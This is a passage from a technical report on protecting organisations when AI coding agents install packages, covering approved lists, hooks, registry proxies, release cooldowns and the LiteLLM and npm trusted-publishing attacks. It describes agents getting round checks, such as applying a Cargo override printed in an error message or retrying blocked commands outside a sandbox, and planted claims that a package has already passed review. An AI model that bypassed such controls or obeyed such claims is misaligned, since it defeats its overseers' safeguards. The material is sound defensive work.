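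For most of these signals, sending a package for review therefore makes more sense than blocking it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection* suggests blocking names that score at least 0.90 and reviewing others that score at least 0.20. A name missing from PyPI scores about 0.98, so the software would block it, while `pyzenith` scores 0.30 and would go to a reviewer. The reviewer's decision then needs to be recorded, or the same package will raise the same warning next time. The security company that used the system from Jiang and colleagues learned this when it flagged a customer's harmless package, partly because the package had no README file. The customer complained that the warning had harmed its reputation, and the developers added an allow-list for customers' packages.

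## Building and enforcing an approved list of packages

An approved list records a reviewer's decision about each package so that software can apply it to every later request. An organisation has to decide what goes on the list, handle requests for packages that are missing from it, and choose where to enforce it. Enforcement ranges from a sentence in the agent's instructions, which is weak, to a network that blocks every package source except the approved one, which is strong.

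### Building the first version

Most organisations can start their list from their lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package their projects install, including packages that other packages brought in. A script can collect the lockfiles from every code repository and merge them. If one project locks `requests` at 2.31.0 and another at 2.34.2, the merged list contains both versions, and somebody has to decide whether to keep the older one.

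A lockfile records which packages a project uses, but not whether anyone has checked them. If an agent has already installed a squatted package, merging the lockfiles would put it on the approved list. Each lockfile's history shows when a package first appeared, so reviewers can concentrate on packages added after agents began installing software. The lockfiles will also contain older human mistakes, such as the `sklearn` placeholder.

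Attackers can fake most of what a registry page displays, so it is a poor place to start when reviewing a new package. A reviewer can instead find the project's own website or code repository independently and check that its install instructions name this package. Official instructions can also be wrong, as Clerk's were, so the reviewer still needs to inspect the package's contents. The reviewer can also check whether the list already has a package for the job, and whether the new one has known vulnerabilities, has an unacceptable licence or runs scripts during installation.

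### What an entry fixes

An entry can approve a name, a name with a range of versions, or a single version.

| Entry | What happens to a new release | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| `requests` | Agents can install it at once | Only when someone removes the package |
| `requests>=2.31,<3` | Agents can install it at once, until version 3 | Whenever a release falls outside the range |
| `requests==2.34.2` | Agents cannot install it until someone approves it | Every release |

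Approving exact versions creates the most work. A list of 1,000 packages that each publish six releases a year requires 500 version decisions a month. Approving version ranges avoids most of that work, but it gives little protection if an intruder takes over an approved package, because the intruder can choose a version number inside the range.

An approved list that is not kept up to date holds projects on old versions, which carry known vulnerabilities. Agents already choose outdated versions without a list. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, ran Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 coding tasks, three times each. Among the runs that used the expected package, Opus chose an outdated version in 29 per cent and DeepSeek in 39 per cent. More than half of these cases came from GitHub Actions, a service for automated builds, where both agents wrote version numbers from memory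 every time. On PyPI and npm, neither agent chose an outdated version, because they let the package manager find the latest release or wrote open-ended version ranges.

YUL is also the name of the tool that Sharma and colleagues built to correct this. It rejects any version requirement that excludes the latest release. But the latest release is not always the safest, and this rule would have steered agents towards the malicious LiteLLM versions during the hours they were available. An approved list can instead direct agents to the newest version that has passed review. It also needs to allow exceptions, since both agents sometimes chose an old version on purpose, for example to support an old version of Java.

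### Packages that other packages require

The `requests` library has long depended on four other packages: `certifi`, `charset-normalizer`, `idna` and `urllib3`. If the list contains only `requests`, the installation fails when pip tries to fetch one of the others. An organisation therefore has to approve each package's whole dependency tree, most of which nobody on its staff chose. ActiveState, which sells a curated catalogue of packages, gives the example of a team that picked 4 packages and got 131 more with them.

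The safest policy is to review every package in the dependency tree as carefully as the one the agent requested, but few teams have time for that. It is less work for a person to review only the requested package while software checks the rest for known malware, vulnerabilities and unacceptable licences. The least work is to accept whatever an approved package requires, which lets that package's maintainers decide what else is installed. They can add a dependency in any release, so someone needs to check the tree again when the version changes.

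pip may run a package's build code to work out its dependency tree, so a review system should resolve dependencies on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

An organisation might want to allow `urllib3` as a dependency but stop agents from requesting it directly. It can enforce this by checking the project's own requirements file, but not through a registry proxy, because pip sends the same request for `urllib3` whether an agent named it or the `requests` package required it.

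### When a package is not on the list

Software can settle many requests without a person:

1. If the registry has no package by that name, the software refuses and tells the agent so.
2. If the list has the package but not the requested version, the software refuses and gives the approved version.
3. If the package exists but is not on the list, the software refuses, suggests any approved package that does the same job, and offers to open a review request.
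4. A reviewer approves or rejects the request, and the software records the decision and the reason.

The first step keeps the queue manageable, because nearly all invented names fail the lookup.

Someone also has to be responsible for the decision. In TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*, Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd says almost no organisation has assigned accountability for a machine's suggestion. One workable rule is to treat the person who started the agent's task as the requester. That person has to explain why the project needs the package, and somebody else decides whether to approve it.

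Some organisations let a second agent make the easier decisions. OpenAI (2026) reports that when its own staff use Codex, a separate agent can approve low-risk actions that fall outside Codex's normal limits, so people see fewer requests. This arrangement covers actions in general, not packages specifically. An agent reviewing packages would need evidence from outside the model's memory, or it could accept the same invented names.

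The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. YUL names each outdated package and the version to use instead. After these messages, Opus ended up with the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an outdated one, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. But in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection. The recommended versions were newer than its training data, and in one run it concluded that version 7 of a tool did not exist.

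Opus never voiced this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent programs. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, a check the user has installed, and instructs the model to treat such messages as coming from the user. OpenCode, which ran DeepSeek, presented the same text as an error with no stated origin. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test either model in the other program, so differences between the models may also play a part.

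A refusal should also give the agent a way to stop. For invented names, YUL prompts the agent to use a real package instead, which could lead it to guess again. It may be better to let the agent finish the rest of the task and leave a person a request for the missing package.

### How much reviewing a list requires

Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 install requests a month and the list covers 97 per cent of them. Reviewers then have 300 requests to handle. The time this takes is:

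$$\text{hours per month} = \frac{N \times (1 - c) \times t}{60}$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests, $c$ is the share that the list covers and $t$ is the number of minutes per review.

| Coverage | Requests to review | At 5 minutes each | At 15 minutes each | At 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 83 hours | 250 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 97% | 300 | 25 hours | 75 hours | 300 hours |
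| 99% | 100 | 8 hours | 25 hours | 100 hours |

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so at 97 per cent coverage, 15-minute reviews would take about half of one person's time, and hour-long reviews would keep nearly two people busy. Raising coverage from 97 to 99 per cent saves as much time as cutting each review from 15 minutes to 5, without making the reviews less thorough.

Reviewers have less work when many requests are for the same packages. If agents request each missing package three times on average, 300 requests cover only 100 packages. But if each of those packages depends on two others that are not on the list, reviewers must check 300 packages.

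If the 97 per cent is the share of individual packages on the list, and an installation needs 20 packages, the chance that the list has all 20 is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54 per cent. This assumes that each package is missing independently of the others. In practice many packages share the same few dependencies, so the real figure would be higher, but agents could still be refused much more often than "97 per cent" suggests.

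*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents and found that only 1.3 per cent added a new dependency. At that rate, about 130 of every 10,000 proposed changes would add one, and an organisation's approved list would already cover some of those. The figure leaves out packages that an agent installed, tried and removed before proposing its change, so the number of install requests could be much higher.

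### Five places to enforce the list

| Where | What it can check | What it misses | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Anything the model considers before acting | Anything the model overlooks or disregards | Nothing prevents the installation |
| Hook in the agent program | The text of a command or file edit | Installations that start inside scripts, and most dependencies | The agent gets the hook's message instead of a result |
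| Wrapper around the package manager | The names and options that reach the package manager | Other installers and direct downloads | The command ends with an error |
| Registry proxy | Every package request sent to it, including dependencies | Packages from anywhere else, and the reason for a request | The package manager gets an error from the server |
| Network rules | The address of each connection | Which package an allowed registry supplies | The connection fails |

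Constrained decoding acts earlier than any of these, but only where an organisation controls the software that runs the model.

Instructions are the easiest to add, and they do help. A team can put the list, or a rule about consulting it, in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes guidance on instructions for coding agents, including a line to prefer the latest stable release. Bagmar and Saraf found that the models that had installed attackers' packages could detect the attack once asked to look for it. Their defence, a short security prompt combined with a hook, closed most of this gap between ability and behaviour.

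A hook is a program that the agent software runs at a fixed point in its work, whatever the model decides. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook in Claude Code can receive each shell command before it runs and block it by returning "deny". Sharma and colleagues report that the hook from Bagmar and Saraf caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios. That hook checks only install commands, while YUL also checks edits to the files that list a project's packages, where agents often type a name and version directly. In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Code to add a package that did not exist and not to look it up. The agent tried to add it, and YUL blocked the edit.

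YUL checks names against the public registry, not an approved list, so it would accept a squatted package at its latest version. It also lets through any install command that doesn't specify a version. The same kind of hook could check an organisation's list instead.

Hooks can only check text that they can parse. YUL missed outdated packages in two runs because it did not parse the section of a Rust configuration file that listed them. It also can't read a package list that a program builds while running. Claude Code's built-in rules for blocking commands have a similar limit. Anthropic warns that a rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program.

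A wrapper runs in place of the package manager, checks each request, and then calls the real one. Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain work this way, but they enforce deny-lists, blocking packages that appear in a malware database. npm also has a built-in command, `npm ci`, that installs what the lockfile records and fails if the lockfile and `package.json` disagree. If automated builds use it, a new package has to appear in the lockfile, where a reviewer can notice it. pip's constraints files limit the versions of the packages they name but let every other package install, so they don't work as approved lists.

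A registry proxy takes the place of the public registry. Administrators set its address as `index-url` in pip or `registry` in npm, and the package manager then sends it every request, including those for dependencies. When the proxy refuses a package that isn't on the approved list, the result can confuse an agent, because pip may report only that it found no matching distribution, as it does for an invented name.

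JFrog's *Coding Agents Just Reopened Your Software Supply Chain Blind Spot* describes a version for Claude Code and Cursor, which the company offers as a preview. At the start of a session, the agent receives the address of the organisation's server. A setup command then configures the package manager to use that server, so that installations started by scripts go there too. The server applies the organisation's policy to each request. JFrog presents this as protection that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, but it covers only requests that reach the server, and the article explains that agents download from public registries by default.

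Network rules can block the public registries, leaving the proxy as the only route to packages. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, can also restrict which programs may connect, so that the package manager can reach the approved registry but the agent program cannot. Without a proxy, network rules are too coarse to act as a package list, because a rule that allows `pypi.org` allows every package on it.

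### Why enforcement should be outside the agent's reach

An instruction to use only listed packages makes an agent less likely to install an unlisted one, but an enforced rule blocks the installation if the agent tries. If an agent would otherwise install 300 unlisted packages a month and obeys the instruction 99 per cent of the time, it will still install three a month. If it can get packages only through a proxy that enforces the list, it will install none, whether or not it obeys the instruction.

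The failures would probably not be random either, because text that gives an agent a bad package name can also give it a reason to ignore the rule, such as a claim that the package has already passed review. That claim has no effect on a proxy, which only compares the name with the list.

A hook is little stronger than an instruction if the agent can change its rule or edit the settings that switch it on. The rule should therefore run under a separate account or on a separate machine, with settings that only an administrator can change. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox, which limits what shell commands can reach, stops those commands from editing its own settings files. OpenAI likewise uses administrator rules for Codex that its staff cannot override.

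### Default settings in coding agents

In late 2026, the main coding agents come with controls on network access, but their default lists often include entire public registries.

| Agent | Default access for the agent's commands | How to leave only the organisation's proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's computer | The user's own access, because the sandbox is off | Turn on the sandbox, allow only the proxy and lock the settings |
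| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Public registries and other listed sites | Clear "Allow package managers" and add the proxy |
| Codex on a developer's computer | None | Allow only the proxy |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | None, except during setup | Start with an empty list and add the proxy |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Public registries and other recommended sites | Switch off the recommended list and repositories' own rules, then add the proxy |

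Turning on Claude Code's sandbox on a developer's computer is not enough to enforce an approved list. By default, commands run unsandboxed if the sandbox fails to start, and Claude may ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Administrators can change these two behaviours with the settings `failIfUnavailable` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, and can use `allowManagedDomainsOnly` to prevent developers from adding allowed addresses. Even with these settings, the sandbox covers only shell commands, so tool servers and hooks run outside it.

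For cloud sessions, the proxy must be reachable from the vendor's network. Anthropic lets an organisation share a ready-made environment with all its members, but administrators can't apply a single list of allowed addresses to the environments members create themselves.

When GitHub's firewall blocks a request from Copilot, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows reviewers the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall does not cover tool servers or setup steps, and GitHub cautions that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

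OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex setup scripts in the cloud have full internet access and that the agent then works offline unless the user decides otherwise. The optional "Common dependencies" list includes `pypi.org`, `npmjs.org` and `github.com`. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that an environment's secrets are available during setup, and that Codex removes them before the agent starts. That protects the secrets from the agent, but not from packages that the setup script installs. If an earlier task added a bad package to the project's requirements file, the next setup could run it with access to both the secrets and the open internet. The setup script therefore needs to use the proxy as well.

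### What restrictions cost

No published study appears to have measured how a package-by-package list affects agents' work. The closest is *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction, based on security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. At the first level, agents had full administrator rights and an open network. The second removed the administrator rights. The third added a list of 205 permitted internet domains, made most of the filesystem read-only and tightened privileges further.

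Under the strictest level, each model's success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running costs rose by between 16 and 167 per cent. Seven of the tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate was 72.5 per cent with no restrictions, 66.9 per cent without administrator rights and 65.1 per cent under the strictest level.

About three-quarters of the loss on those tasks came from removing administrator rights. The domain list, the read-only filesystem and the extra privilege limits together accounted for another 1.8 points. The domain list was permissive, since Davidovich and colleagues adapted it from Claude Code's default list for cloud sessions, which includes public package registries. A list of a few thousand approved packages could cause a larger loss.

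The agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent, while more runs ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked connections. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest level. Its median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because it built tools from source or looked for substitute data after its first approach failed.

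These agents received error messages with no explanation, whereas YUL's messages specified exactly what to change, and most of the agents that received them complied. This is some reason to think that explained refusals would be less disruptive. The comparison is loose, because YUL could always offer a newer version of the same package, while an approved list may not contain a substitute.

An organisation can estimate the disruption in advance. Under the strictest level, success fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent on the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, but from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent on the 32 where it no longer worked. A team could similarly run its recent builds through the proxy before enforcing the list, and add the legitimate packages that fail.

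### Objections to strict lists

The most obvious drawback of an approved list is delay. An agent may finish a task in minutes, while a reviewer may take a day to answer one request. People who are waiting will look for ways around the list, and a list with many unofficial exceptions protects very little. The agent may also write the feature itself instead of requesting a package. In 34 of 180 runs without YUL, Opus never added the package the task was meant to call for. Writing a small function instead of adding a package is often sensible, but a homemade replacement for a cryptography library could be more dangerous than an unreviewed package.

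Reviewers may also start approving everything. In the earlier estimate, 10,000 package references included about four to squatted names. If all four were among the 300 requests for review, a reviewer who approved every request would be right 296 times and might never learn of the four mistakes. Each mistake would allow every agent that uses the list to install a squatted package. Fewer, better-informed reviews would help more than a larger number of reviews, which is another reason to let software reject nonexistent names and wrong versions.

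Strict lists work worst for research and prototyping. When an agent compares ten new libraries, no one can tell in advance which ones the project will need, and reviewing all ten wastes time if the project keeps only one. A tiered list works better. Production systems could accept only reviewed versions, and everyday development could accept any reviewed package within a version range. For experiments, agents could install anything in a disposable sandbox, and a person would review only the packages being considered for the project. If one in five of the packages tried reached that stage, the 300 monthly reviews would drop to 60.

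The sandbox then has to limit the damage an unreviewed package can do. Anthropic argues that this requires both filesystem and network isolation. Without network limits, a malicious package could send out any file it can read, and without filesystem limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. The sandbox should also hold no valuable credentials or private data.

Anthropic also warns that sandboxes reduce the impact of a breach but don't eliminate the risk. If the sandbox can write to the project's files, a malicious package can alter code that someone later runs outside the sandbox. For experiments with unreviewed packages, it is safer to give the agent a copy of the project and have a person review any changes before they go back into the original.

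## When an approved package changes or is taken over

An allow-list that identifies a package only by name also allows releases from whoever later controls that name. In 2025 and 2026, attackers repeatedly published malware under the names of packages that organisations already trusted, often with a stolen login or publishing token. Allowing only files that match the hash of the reviewed file blocks such releases, but it blocks genuine updates too. Making every new release wait a few days stops attacks that somebody notices quickly, but delays security fixes.

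### How control changes hands

Attackers often start with a maintainer's account. In September 2025, attackers put malware into 18 npm packages that developer Josh Junon maintained, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. A week later, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud spread through dozens of maintainers' accounts and published more than 500 malicious versions of 195 packages.

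A Node.js maintainer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland has described receiving one such approach. The messages were unusually professional and urgent, and the sender kept pressing the maintainer to install "review software" from a direct download link. The same campaign targeted the maintainers of Lodash, dotenv and other very widely used packages. To slow some takeovers, npm has since begun making high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. GitHub says this gives the real owner time to respond.

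A second route is the build pipeline, the automated system that tests a project's code and publishes its releases. Pipelines often hold publishing tokens, which a compromised tool running in the pipeline can steal. A third route is an abandoned identity. If a maintainer renames an account or deletes a repository, a stranger may be able to claim the old name, which other systems may still trust. A lapsed email domain can cause the same problem.

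Finally, the maintainer may turn hostile. Nobody steals the maintainer's credentials in this case, so every login and build record is genuine. In the closest recent example, described in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing agent skills, published the copies and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads.

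A hostile publisher can deliver malware without changing the approved files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, which used a Python script that lists its own dependencies. The script named a package without fixing its version. When a reviewer checked the script, that package was harmless or did not exist yet, so there was no malware to find. The publisher could release a malicious version later, and the next run would download it.

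### The attack on LiteLLM

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign behind the LiteLLM attack to 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline. The attackers obtained a PyPI publishing token and used it to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
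|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the project |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM's developers have deleted both versions |

The two approximate times were calculated by adding the intervals PyPI published to the time of the first upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI operates the quarantine. Either way, anyone checking for infected machines should use PyPI's longer window.

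FutureSearch, a company that used LiteLLM in its own product, first reported the attack. The company explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it found the malware because a plugin running inside Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran whenever Python started. That file launched another Python process, which ran the file again, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. Without this bug in the malware, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

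LiteLLM reports that people who used its official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the software and everything it needs) were unaffected, because that image fixes the versions of its dependencies. Corgea (2026), a security vendor, cites an August estimate that the two versions exposed roughly 434,000 build pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations. The estimate is a reconstruction of who could have installed them, not a count of confirmed thefts. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached `telnyx`.

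### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Trusted publishing removes the need for the kind of long-lived token that the LiteLLM attackers stole. npm made it generally available in July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file (a script for GitHub's automated builds) may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

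Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm recognised a package's authorised repository by its slug, `owner/repository`. Suppose Anna authorises `anna/charts` to publish a package, then renames the repository `anna/plots` before publishing anything from it. If she later gives up the account name too, a stranger can register it, create a new `anna/charts`, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish Anna's package. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm was not checking it.

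The flaw affected a package only if nobody had yet published a version of it from the authorised repository, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Zorz's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) puts their combined downloads at more than a million a month, an average of roughly 650 each. Most were therefore minor, though a major package can depend on a minor one. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package, and Myers says it is unknown whether anyone used the flaw maliciously.

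Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says that GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October GitHub announced that an authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes something with it. The first successful release ties the authorisation to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether it did the same for authorisations that maintainers had used before the change.

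Bloom also estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that Bloom blocked one customer's agent from installing an exposed package, though this does not mean the package contained malware. Bloom sells protection against such installs, so it has an interest in these figures, but they suggest that agents install enough software to reach obscure packages regularly.

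### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

If a file's hash matches the one on the approved list, it is the file the reviewer approved, no matter who controls the project now. But the match provides only as much assurance as the review did. After the attack, LiteLLM published the hashes of 20 earlier PyPI releases. Its developers had scanned each file for known signs of the malware and compared its contents with the project's source code, so a download that matches one of those hashes is a file that passed both checks.

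A version number alone gives less protection than a hash, because one release can contain several files. Until July 2026, an attacker with a stolen token could add a new file to an old PyPI release, and a list entry for `requests==2.10` with no hash would have accepted it. PyPI now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), the change came before any known exploitation, but users should not rely on the new rule yet. A hash does not cover anything the approved file downloads when it runs, as in SafeDep's demonstration.

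A digital signature shows that a file was signed with a particular private key. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, but an attacker who stole the private key could sign files that pass the same check. The person checking also needs the right public key. LiteLLM recommends fetching it from a specific commit, which can't be changed, instead of by release tag, because a tag is only as safe as the rules that stop people from moving it.

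A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository and build produced a release. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), npm creates one automatically when a maintainer uses trusted publishing, but not for private repositories. An organisation that requires provenance therefore has to make exceptions for packages built from private repositories.

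A valid provenance record does not show that the maintainer authorised the build. On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 npm packages belonging to Red Hat, a software company, with a credential-stealing program inside. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), by Proulx, reports that the attackers used a maintainer's account to add a false release workflow on temporary branches, which are side copies of the code within the real repository. npm accepted the releases because the workflow's filename matched, and each package received valid provenance. The records correctly named the temporary branches, but Proulx points out that nobody was checking that field. In September, another malicious npm package appeared with valid provenance, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026).

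The table applies four possible checks to the two attacks and to the flaw that Bloom found.

| What the approved list checks | LiteLLM | Red Hat | Reclaimed repository name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package name only | Installs | Installs | Installs |
| Provenance from the expected repository name | Blocks | Installs | Installs |
| Provenance from the expected branch and permanent repository number | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
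| Hash of the reviewed file | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their files from outside the project's build system, so they could not have produced a record naming the project's repository. In the last column, the attacker's repository has the same name the reviewer wrote down, so only its permanent number distinguishes it from the approved one.

Maintainers can prevent some of these attacks themselves. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends filling in npm's optional "Environment" field, which lets a maintainer restrict publishing to chosen branches. Since 3 September 2026, npm has also set new trusted publishers to staged publishing by default, which requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor before anyone can install it.

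None of these checks shows that code is harmless. A hostile maintainer can sign malware with the right key and build it from the right branch, and its provenance record will still be accurate. If a reviewer misses the malware, its hash goes on the approved list.

### Making new releases wait

A cooldown, or minimum release age, applies to each version separately, so every update to a ten-year-old package still has to wait before it can be installed. A minimum age for the package itself would not have stopped the LiteLLM releases.

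More package managers are adding the setting. Gooding (2026) reports in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* that Cargo, which installs Rust packages, gains it in version 1.100, and that developers have to switch it on. Nesbitt (2026) reports a similar option for Microsoft's NuGet in *This Week in Package Management*. Holloran warns in *Dependency Cooldowns* that the units are easy to confuse. npm measures the wait in days, pnpm in minutes and Bun in seconds, so a developer who copies the number 7 from npm to pnpm gets a wait of seven minutes.

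The LiteLLM attack shows how a waiting period works. Suppose an agent runs `pip install litellm` at 12:00 UTC on 24 March. Without a wait, pip installs version 1.82.8, which is 68 minutes old and steals the machine's credentials. With a three-day wait, pip skips both malicious versions and installs an older, clean one. Version 1.82.8 would have become eligible at 10:52 on 27 March, but PyPI had deleted it almost three days earlier.

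The wait must be longer than the time between a malicious release and its removal. Here the deletion came at most 5 hours and 21 minutes after the first upload, so even a six-hour wait would have been enough. That would also have been enough for `telnyx`, which PyPI quarantined in under four hours. But the wait has to apply wherever packages are installed. At FutureSearch, the install came from a plugin, so a wait configured only in the company's own projects might not have helped.

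Enforcement of the waiting period is a weak point. *Dependency cooldowns in rust* (ekse, 2026) describes a developer's test of the Cargo setting with a minimum of 25 days. Cargo automatically chose older versions, including for indirect dependencies, and refused a direct request for a version that was 24 days old. But its error message included the exact setting that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to finish its task could apply it. Cargo would then record the new version in the lockfile and install it from then on without an error. Older versions of Cargo print a warning and ignore the waiting period. A registry proxy avoids both problems because it withholds the new version from every package manager behind it.

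Waiting also protects users only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. The programmer Willison (2026) calls these waiting periods, or cooldowns, probably the best current defence, and hopes others will spot an attack first. If everyone waited a week, fewer people would install a release early enough to notice an attack. Detection would not stop, because registries and security companies scan new releases without installing them on working machines. But in the LiteLLM case, the first report came from a user whose computer had crashed. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive until the usual waiting period has passed.

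### Slower fixes and exceptions

A waiting period delays good releases as well as bad ones. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy, placed between a company and the public registries, that blocks releases less than seven days old. In its first twelve days it blocked 71 downloads, about six a day. The ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases of common tools such as `vite` and `rollup`. Most such blocks are a small inconvenience, since an older version will usually do.

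A cooldown also delays security fixes. If maintainers fix a serious flaw on Monday, a company with a seven-day wait gets the fix the following Monday, and attackers can study the published change in the meantime. Sharma and colleagues criticise cooldowns for this reason. Update bots already find outdated packages late, because they run on a schedule after a developer has submitted the code, and a cooldown adds days to that delay. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research linking outdated dependencies to greater security risk, but also evidence that developers sometimes have to reverse faulty updates, which a short wait can help them avoid.

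The usual compromise is to exempt security fixes from the waiting period. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, has by default waited three days before proposing other updates, but it proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Nesbitt reports that Renovate, another update bot, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir and Erlang, can also lift the wait when the version a project uses has a published security advisory.

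These exceptions work only after the advisory appears. If the maintainers release a fix on Monday and the advisory comes out on Thursday, the project still gets the fix three days late. An organisation may therefore want a person who can approve urgent releases. The evidence for an exception should come from an advisory database or another independent source. Otherwise an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix, and an agent reading the release notes might pass that claim on to the reviewer.

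### Withdrawing an entry and finding installed copies

When an approved package turns out to be malicious, the first step is to block it at the registry proxy. Blocking only the known bad versions may miss others. FutureSearch initially reported LiteLLM 1.82.8, and discovered about an hour and a half after 1.82.8 was released that 1.82.7 was malicious too. It is safer to block every version, then restore each one after somebody checks it. An organisation could have restored LiteLLM 1.82.6 after confirming that its hash matched the published list, and added 1.83.0, the first clean release after the attack, when it came out on 30 March.

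A project's own channels may be unreliable during an attack. On the afternoon of 24 March, the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public report about the malware as "not planned", and hundreds of bots spammed the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the owner's account. A reviewer who assumed from the closure that the package was safe would have left the malware on the approved list.

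Withdrawing an entry stops new installs but does nothing about copies that are already on machines. Deleting a package from PyPI doesn't remove them either. For LiteLLM, a team would have had to look in several places:

| Where a copy may be | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Project lockfiles | Search for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| Installed Python environments | Run `pip show litellm` in each one |
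| Package caches on machines and proxies | Search for `litellm_init.pth`, then empty the cache |
| Docker images built that day | Check the installed version inside each image |
| Temporary build machines | Search the build logs |

Caches matter because a package manager can reinstall a deleted version from them. Build logs can show that a temporary machine installed the malware, which may have leaked the machine's credentials before it was shut down. No installed copy would remain, and a project that did not pin the version may have no lockfile entry either.

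LiteLLM published scripts from its users that search an organisation's build logs for the two versions. By default, the scripts searched the current day's logs up to 12:44 UTC. PyPI's own timings put its quarantine of the project after that. Anyone who ran the scripts on a later day without changing the date, or on the day itself without extending the window, could have missed affected builds.

Scanners can automate much of this search with machine-readable advisories. The LiteLLM record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), identifies the affected package and its registry in a standard format, so a scanner can compare it with an organisation's inventory of installed software. The method fails when nobody has published an advisory. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that eight malicious packages together passed 40,000 downloads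 while some of the threats had no advisory coverage. If an organisation learns of such a package from another source, it can still search for the package's name in its proxy's download records, provided it has kept them.

Uninstalling a compromised package does not secure the credentials it has already stolen. The LiteLLM malware copied passwords, cloud credentials and the keys developers use to log in to servers. It also tried to install a separate backdoor that would remain after LiteLLM was removed. LiteLLM's developers told affected users to replace every credential on the machine and inspect it for further compromise. GitHub now lets administrators of large organisations revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once, but cloud and database passwords still have to be changed separately.

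## Code repositories and agent skills

Users often ask an agent for a repository or a skill by its everyday name, so the model has to supply the exact identifier. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, a study from July 2026, models gave the wrong owner in 92 per cent of answers about recent popular repositories. Most of these mistakes were corrected when the models searched the web before answering, because the projects were real and their pages showed who owned them. Searching helps much less when the model has made up the name of a skill. If an approved list matches everyday names to exact identifiers, the model doesn't have to guess.

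### Requests that give only part of a name

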